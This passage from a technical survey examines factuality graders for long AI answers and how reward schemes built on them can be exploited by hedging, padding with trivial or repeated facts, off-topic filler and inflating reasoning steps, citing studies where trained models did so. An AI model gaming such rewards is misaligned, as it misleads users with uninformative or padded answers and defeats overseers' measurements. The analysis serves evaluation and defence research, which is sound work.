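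MedScore prompts the model to keep each fact with its conditions, return nothing for personal stories, and turn advice into statements that a checker can look up. Phrases such as "I recommend" and "I think" are dropped, and an instruction to do something becomes a claim that doing it helps. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a recommendation to become more active after surgery becomes "Once the soreness starts to subside, trying to gradually increase activities is helpful."

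The prompt is less consistent about hedges. It removes "I think", which can express real doubt. One worked example keeps "may" in "Anabolic steroids may have positive effects on muscle health", but also turns the unhedged statement that steroids carry significant risks into the claim that they "may also carry significant risks". Another example drops "may", changing "may recommend that you see a specialist" to "seeing a specialist is helpful". Extractors tend to follow their worked examples, so this inconsistency could well carry over to real answers.

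### What counts as verifiable

VeriScore produces so few claims from medical answers because of how Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim. It must describe a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it in the real world. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" describes a state. Advice describes neither an event nor a state, and a hypothetical describes something that may never happen.

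The number of claims extracted per sentence varies greatly with the kind of text. Song and colleagues extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, 1.71 from its explanations for laypeople, and 0.03 from its fiction. VeriScore extracted 0.57 per sentence from the medical answers in AskDocsAI.

Human judgments support such a filter. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. The annotators chose SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 comparisons. SAFE had extracted claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number."

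Uncheckable claims can also lower a response's score. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the AskDocsAI claims from its own knowledge and told it to answer "False" whenever it could not verify one. The same responses averaged 32.0% with FActScore's claims and 70.5% with MedScore's. Without a filter for uncheckable claims, a response can lose points for expressing sympathy or mentioning a conversation.

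VeriScore skips advice, while Huang and colleagues treat it as verifiable because medical literature can show whether the recommended action works. One PUMA answer about quick weight loss mentions starvation and laxatives, advises against them, and adds that losing weight quickly is "never healthy". MedScore extracts three claims from it, including "Quick weight loss is not healthy." VeriScore extracts none, so a grader that uses it would not check advice that a reader might follow.

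It is harder to say how much filtering raises scores. When Huang and colleagues checked the AskDocsAI claims against medical texts, the responses scored 45.3% with FActScore's claims, 63.0% with MedScore's and 65.2% with VeriScore's. They attribute VeriScore's small lead over MedScore to its extracting fewer claims, which makes the score's denominator smaller. But removing claims raises the score only if the removed claims would have failed more often than the remaining ones. On PUMA, VeriScore also extracted fewer claims than MedScore, yet it gave a lower score, 56.2% against 61.3%.

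These averages also cover different sets of responses. Huang and colleagues left out any response that produced no claims, which removed 44 of the 300 AskDocsAI responses from VeriScore's average and none from MedScore's. F1@K would instead score each of those 44 responses as zero. A response made up entirely of hedges would therefore be left out of Huang and colleagues' average but would lower an F1@K average.

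### Speculation and ambiguity in Claimify

Claimify also removes speculation. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, it extracts nothing from "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan", and the model's explanation cites the word "could". From a sentence about threatened organisms, it keeps the part about logging and mining but drops the clause that they "may not survive much longer". It also skips the statement that many archaeological discoveries have changed our understanding of history, because it does not name any.

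Claimify has a separate rule for ambiguous sentences. The model checks for words that could refer to several things and for grammar that allows several readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. A sentence passes if a group of readers with the question and the context would probably agree on one reading. They would if the context described Company A as building solar panels and Company B as reducing farms' water use. If it described both companies only as environmental pioneers, readers would not agree, and Claimify would set the sentence aside. To reduce the effect of chance, the model makes this judgment three times, and a sentence has to pass at least twice.

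This rule is useful because the writer would be held responsible for something they did not say if the model guessed wrong. However, Metropolitansky and Larson leave to future work how accurately the model detects ambiguity.

The rule also removes clear statements, because Claimify sets aside the whole sentence even if only part of it is ambiguous. One such sentence says CNN called solar power one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis because it emits no greenhouse gas, then adds that it could dominate the US grid "as early as 10 years from now". The model could not determine which year the ten years started in, or whether the forecast came from CNN or the writer. Claimify therefore dropped the statement about emissions along with the forecast, and would have dropped a false statement in the same place without checking it.

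Sentence order can also matter. When the model judged whether a sentence was ambiguous in the tests, it received none of the sentences after it, so an explanation in the next sentence can't resolve the ambiguity.

Some vague statements are still extracted as claims, and these may be judged either supported or unsupported. Huang and colleagues found that their verifier sometimes accepted claims that were too general, because many documents seemed relevant to them. In a study by Song and colleagues, human annotators could not verify a claim that "a systematic review" on nicotine had appeared in a journal in 2019, because it did not specify which review. The study's grader counts such a claim as unsupported.

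### Three ways to handle "may have caused"

Suppose a response states that contaminated well water may have caused an outbreak of disease, and in fact it did not. A decomposer can do one of three things:

- drop the sentence, as Claimify does with many "could" statements;
- drop the hedge and check "Well water caused the outbreak", much as MedScore does when it removes "I think";
- keep the hedge and check the weaker claim, as in MedScore's first steroid example.

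The table shows the effect on the score if the rest of the response produces eight claims and six of them pass. F1@8 is F1@K with K arbitrarily set to 8.

| Treatment of the hedged sentence | Precision | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the sentence | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drop the hedge; the claim fails | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Keep the hedge; the weaker claim passes | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Keep the hedge; the weaker claim fails | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0.71 |

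If the response had stated without a hedge that the water caused the outbreak, it would have scored 0.67 and 0.71. The hedge therefore avoids a penalty when the decomposer drops the sentence, although the reader still sees the suggestion about the water.

Dropping the hedge closes this loophole, but the grader then treats an honestly uncertain response as if it were confidently wrong. It also misrepresents what the response said. Metropolitansky and Larson require that an extracted claim be true whenever the source text is true, and "caused" can be false when "may have caused" is true. Checking for this property could catch lost hedges, including any lost when a model paraphrases the response before claims are extracted. In their test, 99.0% of Claimify's claims and 99.2% of VeriScore's had the property, compared with 89.1% of DnD's. Those figures cover every kind of unsupported claim, so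 they don't show how often a hedge was lost.

Keeping the hedge is the most faithful option, but the verdict then depends on what "may" means. If it means the evidence leaves the possibility open, the claim was reasonable before investigators cleared the well and wrong afterwards. A lenient verifier might instead look for evidence that contaminated water can cause outbreaks, which is true whatever happened in this case. The false suggestion would then get full credit, giving the response its highest score in the table. People also find such small differences hard to judge. Song and colleagues list a mismatch between "can" in a claim and "could" in the evidence among the reasons their annotators disagreed.

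A little algebra shows when hedging would pay under a grader that drops hedged sentences. Let n be the number of other claims, k the number of those that pass, and p the probability that a further statement would pass if the writer made it plainly. Making it plainly gives an expected precision of (k + p)/(n + 1), while hedging leaves precision at k/n. The plain statement is better only if

p > k/n.

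In the example, a writer who wanted the highest precision would hedge every statement that had less than a 75% chance of passing. The recall term in F1@K weakens this incentive. As long as the response has fewer than K supported claims, hedging a statement raises the score only if its chance of passing is below k/(n + K), which is half the current F1 score. Here that threshold is 0.375, so hedging helps only with statements that are probably wrong.

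If the grader drops the hedge instead, hedging doesn't change the score. The writer could still gain by omitting the statement, at the same thresholds. For the reader, omitting a statement is quite different from hedging it, since an omitted statement can't mislead anyone, although omission can also hide a useful warning.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether a model trained on such a score would learn to hedge more, and neither do the extraction experiments above, which didn't train one. It plausibly would, because adding "may" is easier than finding out whether something is true.

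### Treating hedges as part of the claim

A grader can also check whether a hedge matches the evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies models that search the web and write long reports with citations. It uses "smoothing" for conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. Its grader treats hedges as part of what a claim asserts, from extraction to the final score.

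The extractor, GPT-5-mini, selects a report's main conclusions and copies each as a passage of roughly 15 to 80 words, without breaking it into atomic facts. Each passage must include any hedges, contrasts and limits on scope from the same or neighbouring sentences. The prompt calls extracting only the assertive half of a hedged statement "the worst possible error", and the model must skip a conclusion if it can't include the rest coherently. Forecasts and recommendations count as claims if they are still worded as forecasts and recommendations. The grader can therefore judge content that VeriScore or Claimify would often exclude.

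The model then searches the cited documents for evidence for and against each claim. A hedge changes what counts as evidence against a claim. If a report concludes that a method is "usually best", findings that other methods often beat it count against the claim, but findings that they sometimes beat it don't. When a finding only confirms a limitation the claim already states, the model labels it separately and doesn't count it against the claim.

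Finally, GPT-5 scores each claim from 1 to 5 by how much it would have to change to match the evidence. A score of 1 means no change, 2 means adding a caveat, 3 means revising an important part such as the scope or confidence, 4 means narrowing or rebalancing the whole conclusion, and 5 means replacing it. A hedged claim therefore gets a good (low) score only when the evidence is uncertain in the same way. For example, "may have caused" would get a low score if the documents left the cause of the outbreak open and a high score if they had ruled out the well.

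Singha Roy and colleagues graded seven systems on four sets of research questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged between 1.66 and 1.95, and Google's Gemini Deep Research between 3.05 and 3.27. For every system on every set, at least 22% of the claims scored 3 or worse. Overclaiming was thus common in these reports, and a grader that removed the hedges from claims could not have distinguished a careful report from an overconfident one.

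They also tested whether changing the instructions would improve the scores, where lower is better. They told GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to match their claims to the evidence, with or without the full text of the documents cited in the models' first reports.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports, written with web search | 1.95 | 2.54 |
| Web search with the instructions | 1.88 | 2.23 |
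| Full documents without the instructions | 1.80 | 2.38 |
| Full documents with the instructions | 1.52 | 1.78 |

The instructions helped much more when the models were also given the documents. Singha Roy and colleagues observe that the revised claims often kept the main conclusion but added limitations and dropped language that was too final. This suggests that much of the improvement was genuine, because the models needed the evidence to hedge in the right places. But Claude Sonnet 5 also improved noticeably with the instructions alone, and some of that gain may have come just from more cautious wording.

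A report with only weak conclusions could score very well, because the judge does not penalise a claim for leaving findings out. The extraction prompt limits this by requiring claims specific enough to check, but a claim can meet that standard and still be too cautious to be useful.

It is also harder to judge how much a claim overclaims than whether it is true. When two annotators scored 73 claims, their scores matched on 58% and were within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 matched the first annotator on 56% of the claims, about as often as the second annotator did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the first annotator on only 19% and generally gave harsher scores. How much a hedge helps can therefore depend on which model judges it.

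### Reporting coverage beside precision

A grader that excludes uncheckable text can also report its coverage, the share of the checkable content that its claims capture. Metropolitansky and Larson measure coverage by having a model divide each sentence into elements, label each element as verifiable or unverifiable, and decide whether the extracted claims cover it. They reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the model's coverage decisions. If a sentence says that the American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes, the claim that it has "numerous stars and stripes" misses both numbers, even though the sentence yielded a claim.

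| Extractor | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore is the best of the four at excluding unverifiable content, but it misses almost half of the verifiable content. A grader that reported only factual precision would not show these omissions.

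Huang and colleagues use a simpler measure on PUMA, where human annotators had already marked which parts of each answer contained causes, suggestions or general information. An answer's score is the share of its claims that these parts support, and an answer that contains such parts but yields no claims gets −1. This penalty lowered VeriScore's average from 82.2% to 47.5% and MedScore's from 65.1% to 63.4%. It applies only when an answer yields no claims, so a writer could avoid it by stating one safe fact and hedging everything else.

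Both measures can show that an extractor is too strict, but they are less useful against a writer who hedges, because they count only content that someone has classified as verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotator guidelines list "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation with no factual claim, so an extractor that drops this sentence has made no mistake by that standard. A writer who adds "could" to a statement may therefore remove it from both the precision and coverage scores.

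A more direct measure would be the share of a response's sentences that produced no claims for any reason. Claimify already labels sentences that have no verifiable claims or that it can't disambiguate, so a grader could count both kinds for each response. In the outbreak example, the grader would report a precision of 0.75 on eight claims, with one sentence set aside. A reviewer could read that sentence and judge whether the hedge was reasonable.

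This figure would have to be compared between responses to the same question, since an honest answer about an uncertain diagnosis should contain more hedges than a biography. Making it part of a training reward would also be risky. If a model lost points for every excluded sentence, stating a guess as fact would raise its expected reward whenever the guess was likely enough to pass the check.

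## Repeated and filler facts under claim-counting scores

Hedging raises factual precision by keeping doubtful statements out of the count. A writer can also raise it by adding statements that are sure to pass. In an extreme example from *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a biography of Joe Biden that states "Biden is a human" ten times can reach a perfect score. The decomposer extracts claims one sentence at a time without checking for duplicates, so ten copies of one sentence count as ten supported claims.

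Padding also raises the score of a response that contains errors. If k of its n claims pass and the writer adds m more that pass, precision rises from k/n to (k + m)/(n + m). A biography with 15 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.50. Adding 20 trivial supported claims raises the score to 35/50, or 0.70, without correcting any errors.

Re-dividing a response differs from adding sentences to it, because the response asserts the same things and the decomposer splits them into more units. A grader can ignore an added sentence that it recognises as repeated, trivial or off-topic, but it can't ignore half of a fact on those grounds, because that half is also informative.

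### Attacks with trivial and repeated facts

Jiang and colleagues trained models to write padded biographies. They first wrote examples for five people in two styles. The trivial style has sentences such as "Song Kang has a name", and the repetitive style rewords a single fact, such as Emmett Skilton's birth in New Zealand, about twenty times. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced more text in each style. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned that model and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results, so that both would write padded biographies when given an ordinary request.

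The table gives factual precision in percent, for biographies and for three other subjects.

| Subject and grader | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 35.4 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 36.0 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 72.7 |
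| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 75.8 | 80.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 49.5 | 39.5 |

On biographies, GPT-2's trivial sentences score 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones under FActScore. The gain is smaller where ordinary text already scores above 80, and GPT-2 shows no gain in medicine. Its repetitive biographies also score poorly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must know at least one true fact about a person before repeating that fact can raise its score.

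In a second experiment, they took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, had a model falsify each one with probability one half, and merged the claims into fluent text. Then they appended padding from the fine-tuned models. With fewer than ten sentences of padding, the falsified biography scored higher than the unfalsified one.

Padding can also raise scores from graders that don't count claims. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) edited summaries that contained errors and scored them with six metrics. Appending random sentences from the source document often raised the score as much as correcting the errors did. GPT-4o-mini, which they asked to rate each summary's consistency with its source, was among the exceptions.

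These results show what the graders accept. Jiang and colleagues' models learned to pad from handwritten examples, so we can't tell from their scores whether a model would discover padding when trained for a higher score.

### How CORE selects claims

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, also called CORE, sits between the decomposer and the verifier. It selects an informative, non-repetitive subset of the claims and passes only that subset to the verifier.

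CORE detects repetition through entailment. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A model trained to recognise entailment compares every pair of claims, and CORE never selects two claims if either entails the other. Rewordings such as "was born in New Zealand" and "was born in NZ" entail each other, so CORE keeps at most one. The rule also applies when one claim is a vaguer version of another. From a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, a decomposer might return four claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. Each entails the next, so CORE keeps only one.

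Informativeness decides which one. Jiang and colleagues wrote nine "bleached" claims that hold for almost anyone with a biography, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A second model estimates how probable a claim c is, given a bleached claim h, and the weight of c is

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h).

A claim with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. CORE takes the minimum, so a claim counts as uninformative if any one of the nine makes it likely. It also subtracts a small constant from every weight and uses an entailment check to give negative weights to claims that follow from a bleached claim, so the selection leaves them out.

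The selection itself is an integer programme, an optimisation in which each variable is a whole number. Let xᵢ be 1 if CORE selects claim i and 0 if it doesn't. CORE then maximises

w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N,

where xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair in which one claim entails the other. A further constraint requires the source sentences to entail at least a set share of the selected claims, which guards against claims that the decomposer invented. The final score is the precision of the selected claims.

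Adding CORE to FActScore lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary biographies only from 54.0% to 49.6%, but the score of its trivial ones fell from 83.0% to 36.2% and that of its repetitive ones from 78.0% to 21.9%. The score of GPT-2's trivial biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%. In the experiment with falsified biographies, padding never raised the falsified version's score above the clean one's.

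Removing duplicates can't explain all of that drop. If a response states one true fact twenty times, removing the duplicates should leave one true claim and a precision of 100%. Responses with no claims left to check may be lowering the averages. The selection also favours the most informative wording in a group, which is often the most likely to be false. "Is of Indian descent" asserts something different from "is an Indian citizen", and a list of loose rewordings can easily contain a false one. Jiang and colleagues had no human judgments of what the padded biographies should score. Their evidence is that padding no longer raised scores and that the two models' ordinary abilities still affected them.

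The remedy depends on its component models, though the choice of entailment model mattered little. Scores calculated with three different entailment models correlated at 0.98 or higher on ordinary biographies.

### Where CORE meets re-dividing

If the decomposer returns both a claim and its parts, CORE can select either. With equal weights it would always select the parts, because they add more to the total. With informativeness weights, it selects the whole claim c₁ over its parts c₂ and c₃ whenever P(c₁) < P(c₂) · P(c₃), given the bleached claims. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a writer who doesn't know how a coin landed and states both outcomes. Checking "heads" and "tails" separately gives 50%, while checking "heads and tails" gives 0%, because the combined claim is impossible.

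For ordinary facts the benefit is smaller. If two parts are independent, the probability of the whole equals the product of theirs, so keeping the whole ties with keeping the parts. If the decomposer returns only the parts, CORE can't select the whole. It keeps and counts both parts because neither entails the other.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the same ordinary biographies through a second prompt, from Wanner and colleagues' earlier work, that splits text more finely. Precision fell from 54.0% to 53.9% without CORE and from 49.6% to 48.3% with it. This matches Wanner and colleagues' results, in which average precision stayed the same while the claim count doubled. Both comparisons change the decomposer and not the text, so neither is evidence of steering.

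### Training a model on claim-based rewards

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning to make a model's long answers more factual. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and calculated the reward with a fast version of VeriScore. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B.

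The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail. The third is meant to reward relevance, and its B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

Chen and colleagues included the relevance term because a mostly irrelevant answer scored well on both precision and detail in early experiments. When they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model answered that he is an immigration attorney, offered to talk about immigration law instead, and added a long list of correct facts about it.

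They then trained versions with different weights and tested them on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
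| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone made the answers more accurate and more detailed, yet GPT-4o preferred them only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small reward for detail raised precision further, even though more detail normally means more chances to be wrong. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, and a larger weight on detail lowered it to 45.7%.

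This evidence comes from trained models, unlike the attacks on FActScore, and it concerns added content. But GPT-4o's preferences are only a proxy for relevance, since a win rate can also fall for other reasons, such as tone. Chen and colleagues used no human raters, and they acknowledge that training against one grader may teach a model that grader's quirks.

The precision term alone encourages padding. If an answer has 40 claims and 30 are supported, F/(T + 1) is 30/41, or 0.732. Adding one more supported claim raises it to 31/42, a gain of 0.006. The detail term adds only 0.003 for the same claim when λ is 0.1, and 0.0003 when λ is 0.01. With precision alone, an extra claim raises the expected reward if it has more than a 73% chance of being judged supported. A general fact about immigration law easily clears that threshold, but a specific fact about a little-known lawyer may not.

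When λ is 0.1, the threshold falls to about 65%, so somewhat riskier claims also become worth including. That fits the rise in unsupported claims in the last row of the table. Padding can also outweigh the relevance term, which is worth at most 0.1. In this example, adding 25 true but irrelevant claims would raise the precision term by slightly more than that.

### An independent reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual, including Chen and colleagues', and also compared all five on one base model with the same tests. None clearly improved on the base model, apart from a small gain on one measure for Chen and colleagues' method and a misleading gain for a method whose model had started giving one-word answers.

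"Filler" here means claims that the evidence supports but that don't address the question. The methods that still gave long answers each produced filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies (36% to 46%). In the reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

When asked to write about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and named some famous ones. This response scored 0.93 on the precision term, which requires at least 13 supported claims. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model instead described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

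These answers begin much like the one about Leon Wildes, by stating that the model has little or no information. Had the model stopped there, the answer would probably have contained no verifiable claims, and the precision term would have been 0/(0 + 1) = 0. The reward therefore encourages a model that lacks the answer to continue with text about something else.

The reproduction doesn't show that training caused the filler. Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth of the published number of training steps, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and saw the reward stay almost flat. The untrained model also produced filler. On biographies, a relevance filter removed about 12% of the untrained model's supported claims and 11% of the trained model's. On a set of more varied instructions, it removed 20% and 25%, respectively. The study therefore shows that the reward credits filler, while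 Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that longer training leads a model to exploit this.

VeriScore also counted near-duplicates, accepting both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as supported claims from a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers. Training doesn't necessarily increase such repetition, even when the score would reward it. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with FactAlign, a 2024 method that favours responses with above-average F1@100. The share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%.

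Of these experiments, the same run comes closest to showing re-dividing in a trained model. The average response shortened from 705 words to 593, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. The model may have packed more facts into each sentence, or it may have written in a form that the decomposer splits more finely. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, which suggests that at least some of the content was new. The F1@100 score fell despite the higher claim density. Training on step-based rewards has produced clearer cases of inflated unit counts.

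### Rewarding the count, or requiring every claim to pass

Chen and colleagues' detail term counts only supported claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a cruder version that counts all claims, true or not. Their main reward for long answers was 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, with a deduction of up to 0.2 for giving little information and another for faulty formatting.

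Models trained on this reward became more accurate but made fewer claims. On FActScore's biography questions, the average number of claims from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 16.6 to 8.0, while the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. A version whose reasoning the grader ignored averaged 5.2 claims. The trained Qwen models also refused about 30% of these questions, and Wang and colleagues' accuracy measure counts a refusal with no claims as correct. Some of this is an improvement, since a model should say so when it doesn't know about a person. But Wang and colleagues describe overly brief and uninformative answers as reward hacking.

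The deduction was probably too small to prevent this. Suppose each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing. An answer with 17 claims then earns the full reward about 17% of the time, and one with five claims about 59% of the time. Cutting twelve claims raises the average reward by about 0.42, more than twice the largest possible deduction.

The brevity must come from the model leaving content out, because dividing the text differently doesn't change an "all correct" score unless the verifier makes mistakes.

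Wang and colleagues then tried two other ways to encourage detail. In the first, a judge compared each answer with the untrained model's and gave a bonus if the new answer was more informative. This did not raise the claim count much. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. The second used the ratio of the answer's claim count to the untrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers grew longer late in training, but this approach had the lowest accuracy of the three on all three sets of test questions.

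A ratio like this rewards adding new content and dividing the same content more finely equally. If the model had only divided the same content more finely, accuracy should have stayed roughly the same, apart from extra verifier mistakes. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the model mostly added statements, many of them false. Chen and colleagues' model added true statements instead, plausibly because their reward counted a claim only if the evidence supported it.

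### Filtering by relevance and importance

CORE's entailment check and informativeness weights would not catch a filler claim like "Garden designers consider the soil type", which neither repeats another claim nor follows from "Diego Suarez is a person". Jiang and colleagues therefore allow a further weight of 0 or 1, set by a model that judges whether the sentence the claim came from is relevant.

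Another option is to score only the claims that are vital to the question, as Wanner and colleagues do in *All Claims Are Equal*. GPT-4o labels claims as vital regardless of whether they are true, and "vital precision" is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports.

The table shows what each kind of filter should do if it works as intended. The entries follow from the rules and are not test results.

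| Change to the response | Entailment check | Informativeness weights | Relevance filter | Vital claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates a vital fact ten times | Keeps one copy | Keep all copies | Keeps all copies | Keeps all copies |
| Adds "She is a person" | Removes it if another claim entails it | Remove it | May keep it | Removes it |
| Adds a true fact about something else | Keeps it | Keep it | Removes it | Removes it |
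| States one fact as two separate halves | Keeps both | Keep both | Keeps both | Keeps both if both are vital |

No filter in the table undoes re-dividing, and each one misses some kind of padding, so a grader would need several together.

Relevance is also hard to judge. Amatya and colleagues' filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the more varied instructions. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand and agreed on only 84% of them, even with a written rule to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The true effect of filler is therefore smaller than the drops in precision suggest.

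A strict filter that gives no credit for claims the user didn't ask about would discourage useful background. For example, a model answering a question about a drug could learn to leave out a dangerous interaction that the user didn't ask about.

The grader's designers also have to decide how to score a response after claims are filtered out as irrelevant. Suppose a response has eight relevant claims, six of them true, and four true claims about something else. Without a filter it scores 10/12, or 0.83. If the filter drops the four irrelevant claims entirely, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. It would be the same if all four were false, so a writer could add false off-topic claims without lowering the score. Keeping the four in the denominator prevents this but counts true irrelevant claims as errors, giving 6/12, or 0.50. A grader could avoid both problems by ignoring irrelevant claims that are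 true and counting false ones as errors, but then it would have to check every irrelevant claim.

Importance labels worked well for questions with one correct answer, but less well for open-ended questions. When Wanner and colleagues falsified the key fact in single-answer responses, vital precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7%, a much larger drop than FActScore's. For open-ended questions, it fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%. GPT-4o had labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital in an open-ended answer, but only about 4 of 22 in a single-answer one. Wanner and colleagues note that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation in a biography. They also leave open where numerical weights should come from, since these might depend on the user and the topic.

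Deciding what matters before reading the response avoids several of these problems. Wanner and colleagues also score answers against "nuggets", pieces of information that a model extracts from reference documents for each question and labels as vital or okay. The score is the share of nuggets that the answer contains. Repeating a nugget, splitting it across two sentences or surrounding it with filler doesn't raise the score, because the list doesn't depend on the response. Omitting a nugget lowers it. Deleting the key information from single-answer responses left FActScore almost unchanged, at 82.8% against 82.6%, but cut the share of vital nuggets from 52.4% to 27.5%.

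Nugget scoring requires someone to supply suitable documents for every question. Ordinary answers to open-ended questions contained only 24.4% of all nuggets, partly because a good biography can include different facts from the documents. A nugget score also doesn't reflect false statements about anything not on the list, so the grader would still need to extract claims from the response to find them.

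## Step markers in reinforcement learning with process rewards

Training on step rewards has changed how models divide their text, an effect that the training experiments on claims never isolated. When a process reward model (PRM) scored the steps in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, some models learned to mark many more steps and others learned to put a whole solution into one step. Which of these happened depended on how the reward combined the step verdicts.

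Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, report both changes from one project, also called ScalePRM. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model from Alibaba, as the solver. They first fine-tuned it on 113,000 problems with solutions by a larger model, which had put each step inside step tags and the final answer inside an answer tag. The PRM relied on these tags to tell the steps apart, so the solver controlled where each step began and ended.

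The PRM is generative, so it writes its judgments as text. It explains whether each step is right, labels the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no on the final answer. It was trained without reference answers. A larger model checked every practice solution 16 times, and the PRM learned from a check that matched the majority verdict on every step.

The reinforcement learning used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The solver writes 16 solutions to a problem, and each receives a reward. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

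In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the PRM's final verdict y is yes and 0 if it is no. The PRM still works through the steps before reaching that verdict, but the number of steps does not affect the reward. Solvers trained this way averaged 41.1% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 38% for solvers trained on reference answers. Rahman and colleagues then tried three ways of adding the step verdicts to the training signal, all of which let the solver gain by changing its steps.

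### Inflating the number of steps

One version adds the share of correct steps. If the PRM labels k of n steps correct, the reward is

0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y.

Each wrong step lowers the reward for an n-step solution by 0.4/n, so the penalty per error is smaller when the solution has more steps. Suppose the PRM marks the final answer correct but two steps wrong. The reward is 0.4 · (17/19) + 0.6, or 0.958, with 19 steps and 0.4 · (37/39) + 0.6, or 0.979, with 39.

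The difference is only 0.022, but GRPO can magnify it. If half of the 16 solutions have 19 steps and half have 39, and all have two errors and a favourable verdict, only step count separates their rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the shorter solutions an advantage of −1 and the longer ones +1. That gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a group where half the answers are right. In that second group, the extra steps add only about 0.07 to the advantage. Step count therefore matters most on problems where the solver nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

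Rahman and colleagues observed this inflation in training. The average number of steps rose steadily along with the reward, and the solver ended up with the lowest accuracy of the four versions. They give an example problem that asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which "17" divides "97". The solver used 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, and reached the correct answer, 70, both times.

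Some of the growth comes from dividing the same content more finely. The early solution converts "17" to b + 7 in one step, while the later one uses three steps to introduce the number, write it as 1 · b + 7 and simplify it. The rest is closer to padding, such as an opening step that reads "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used."

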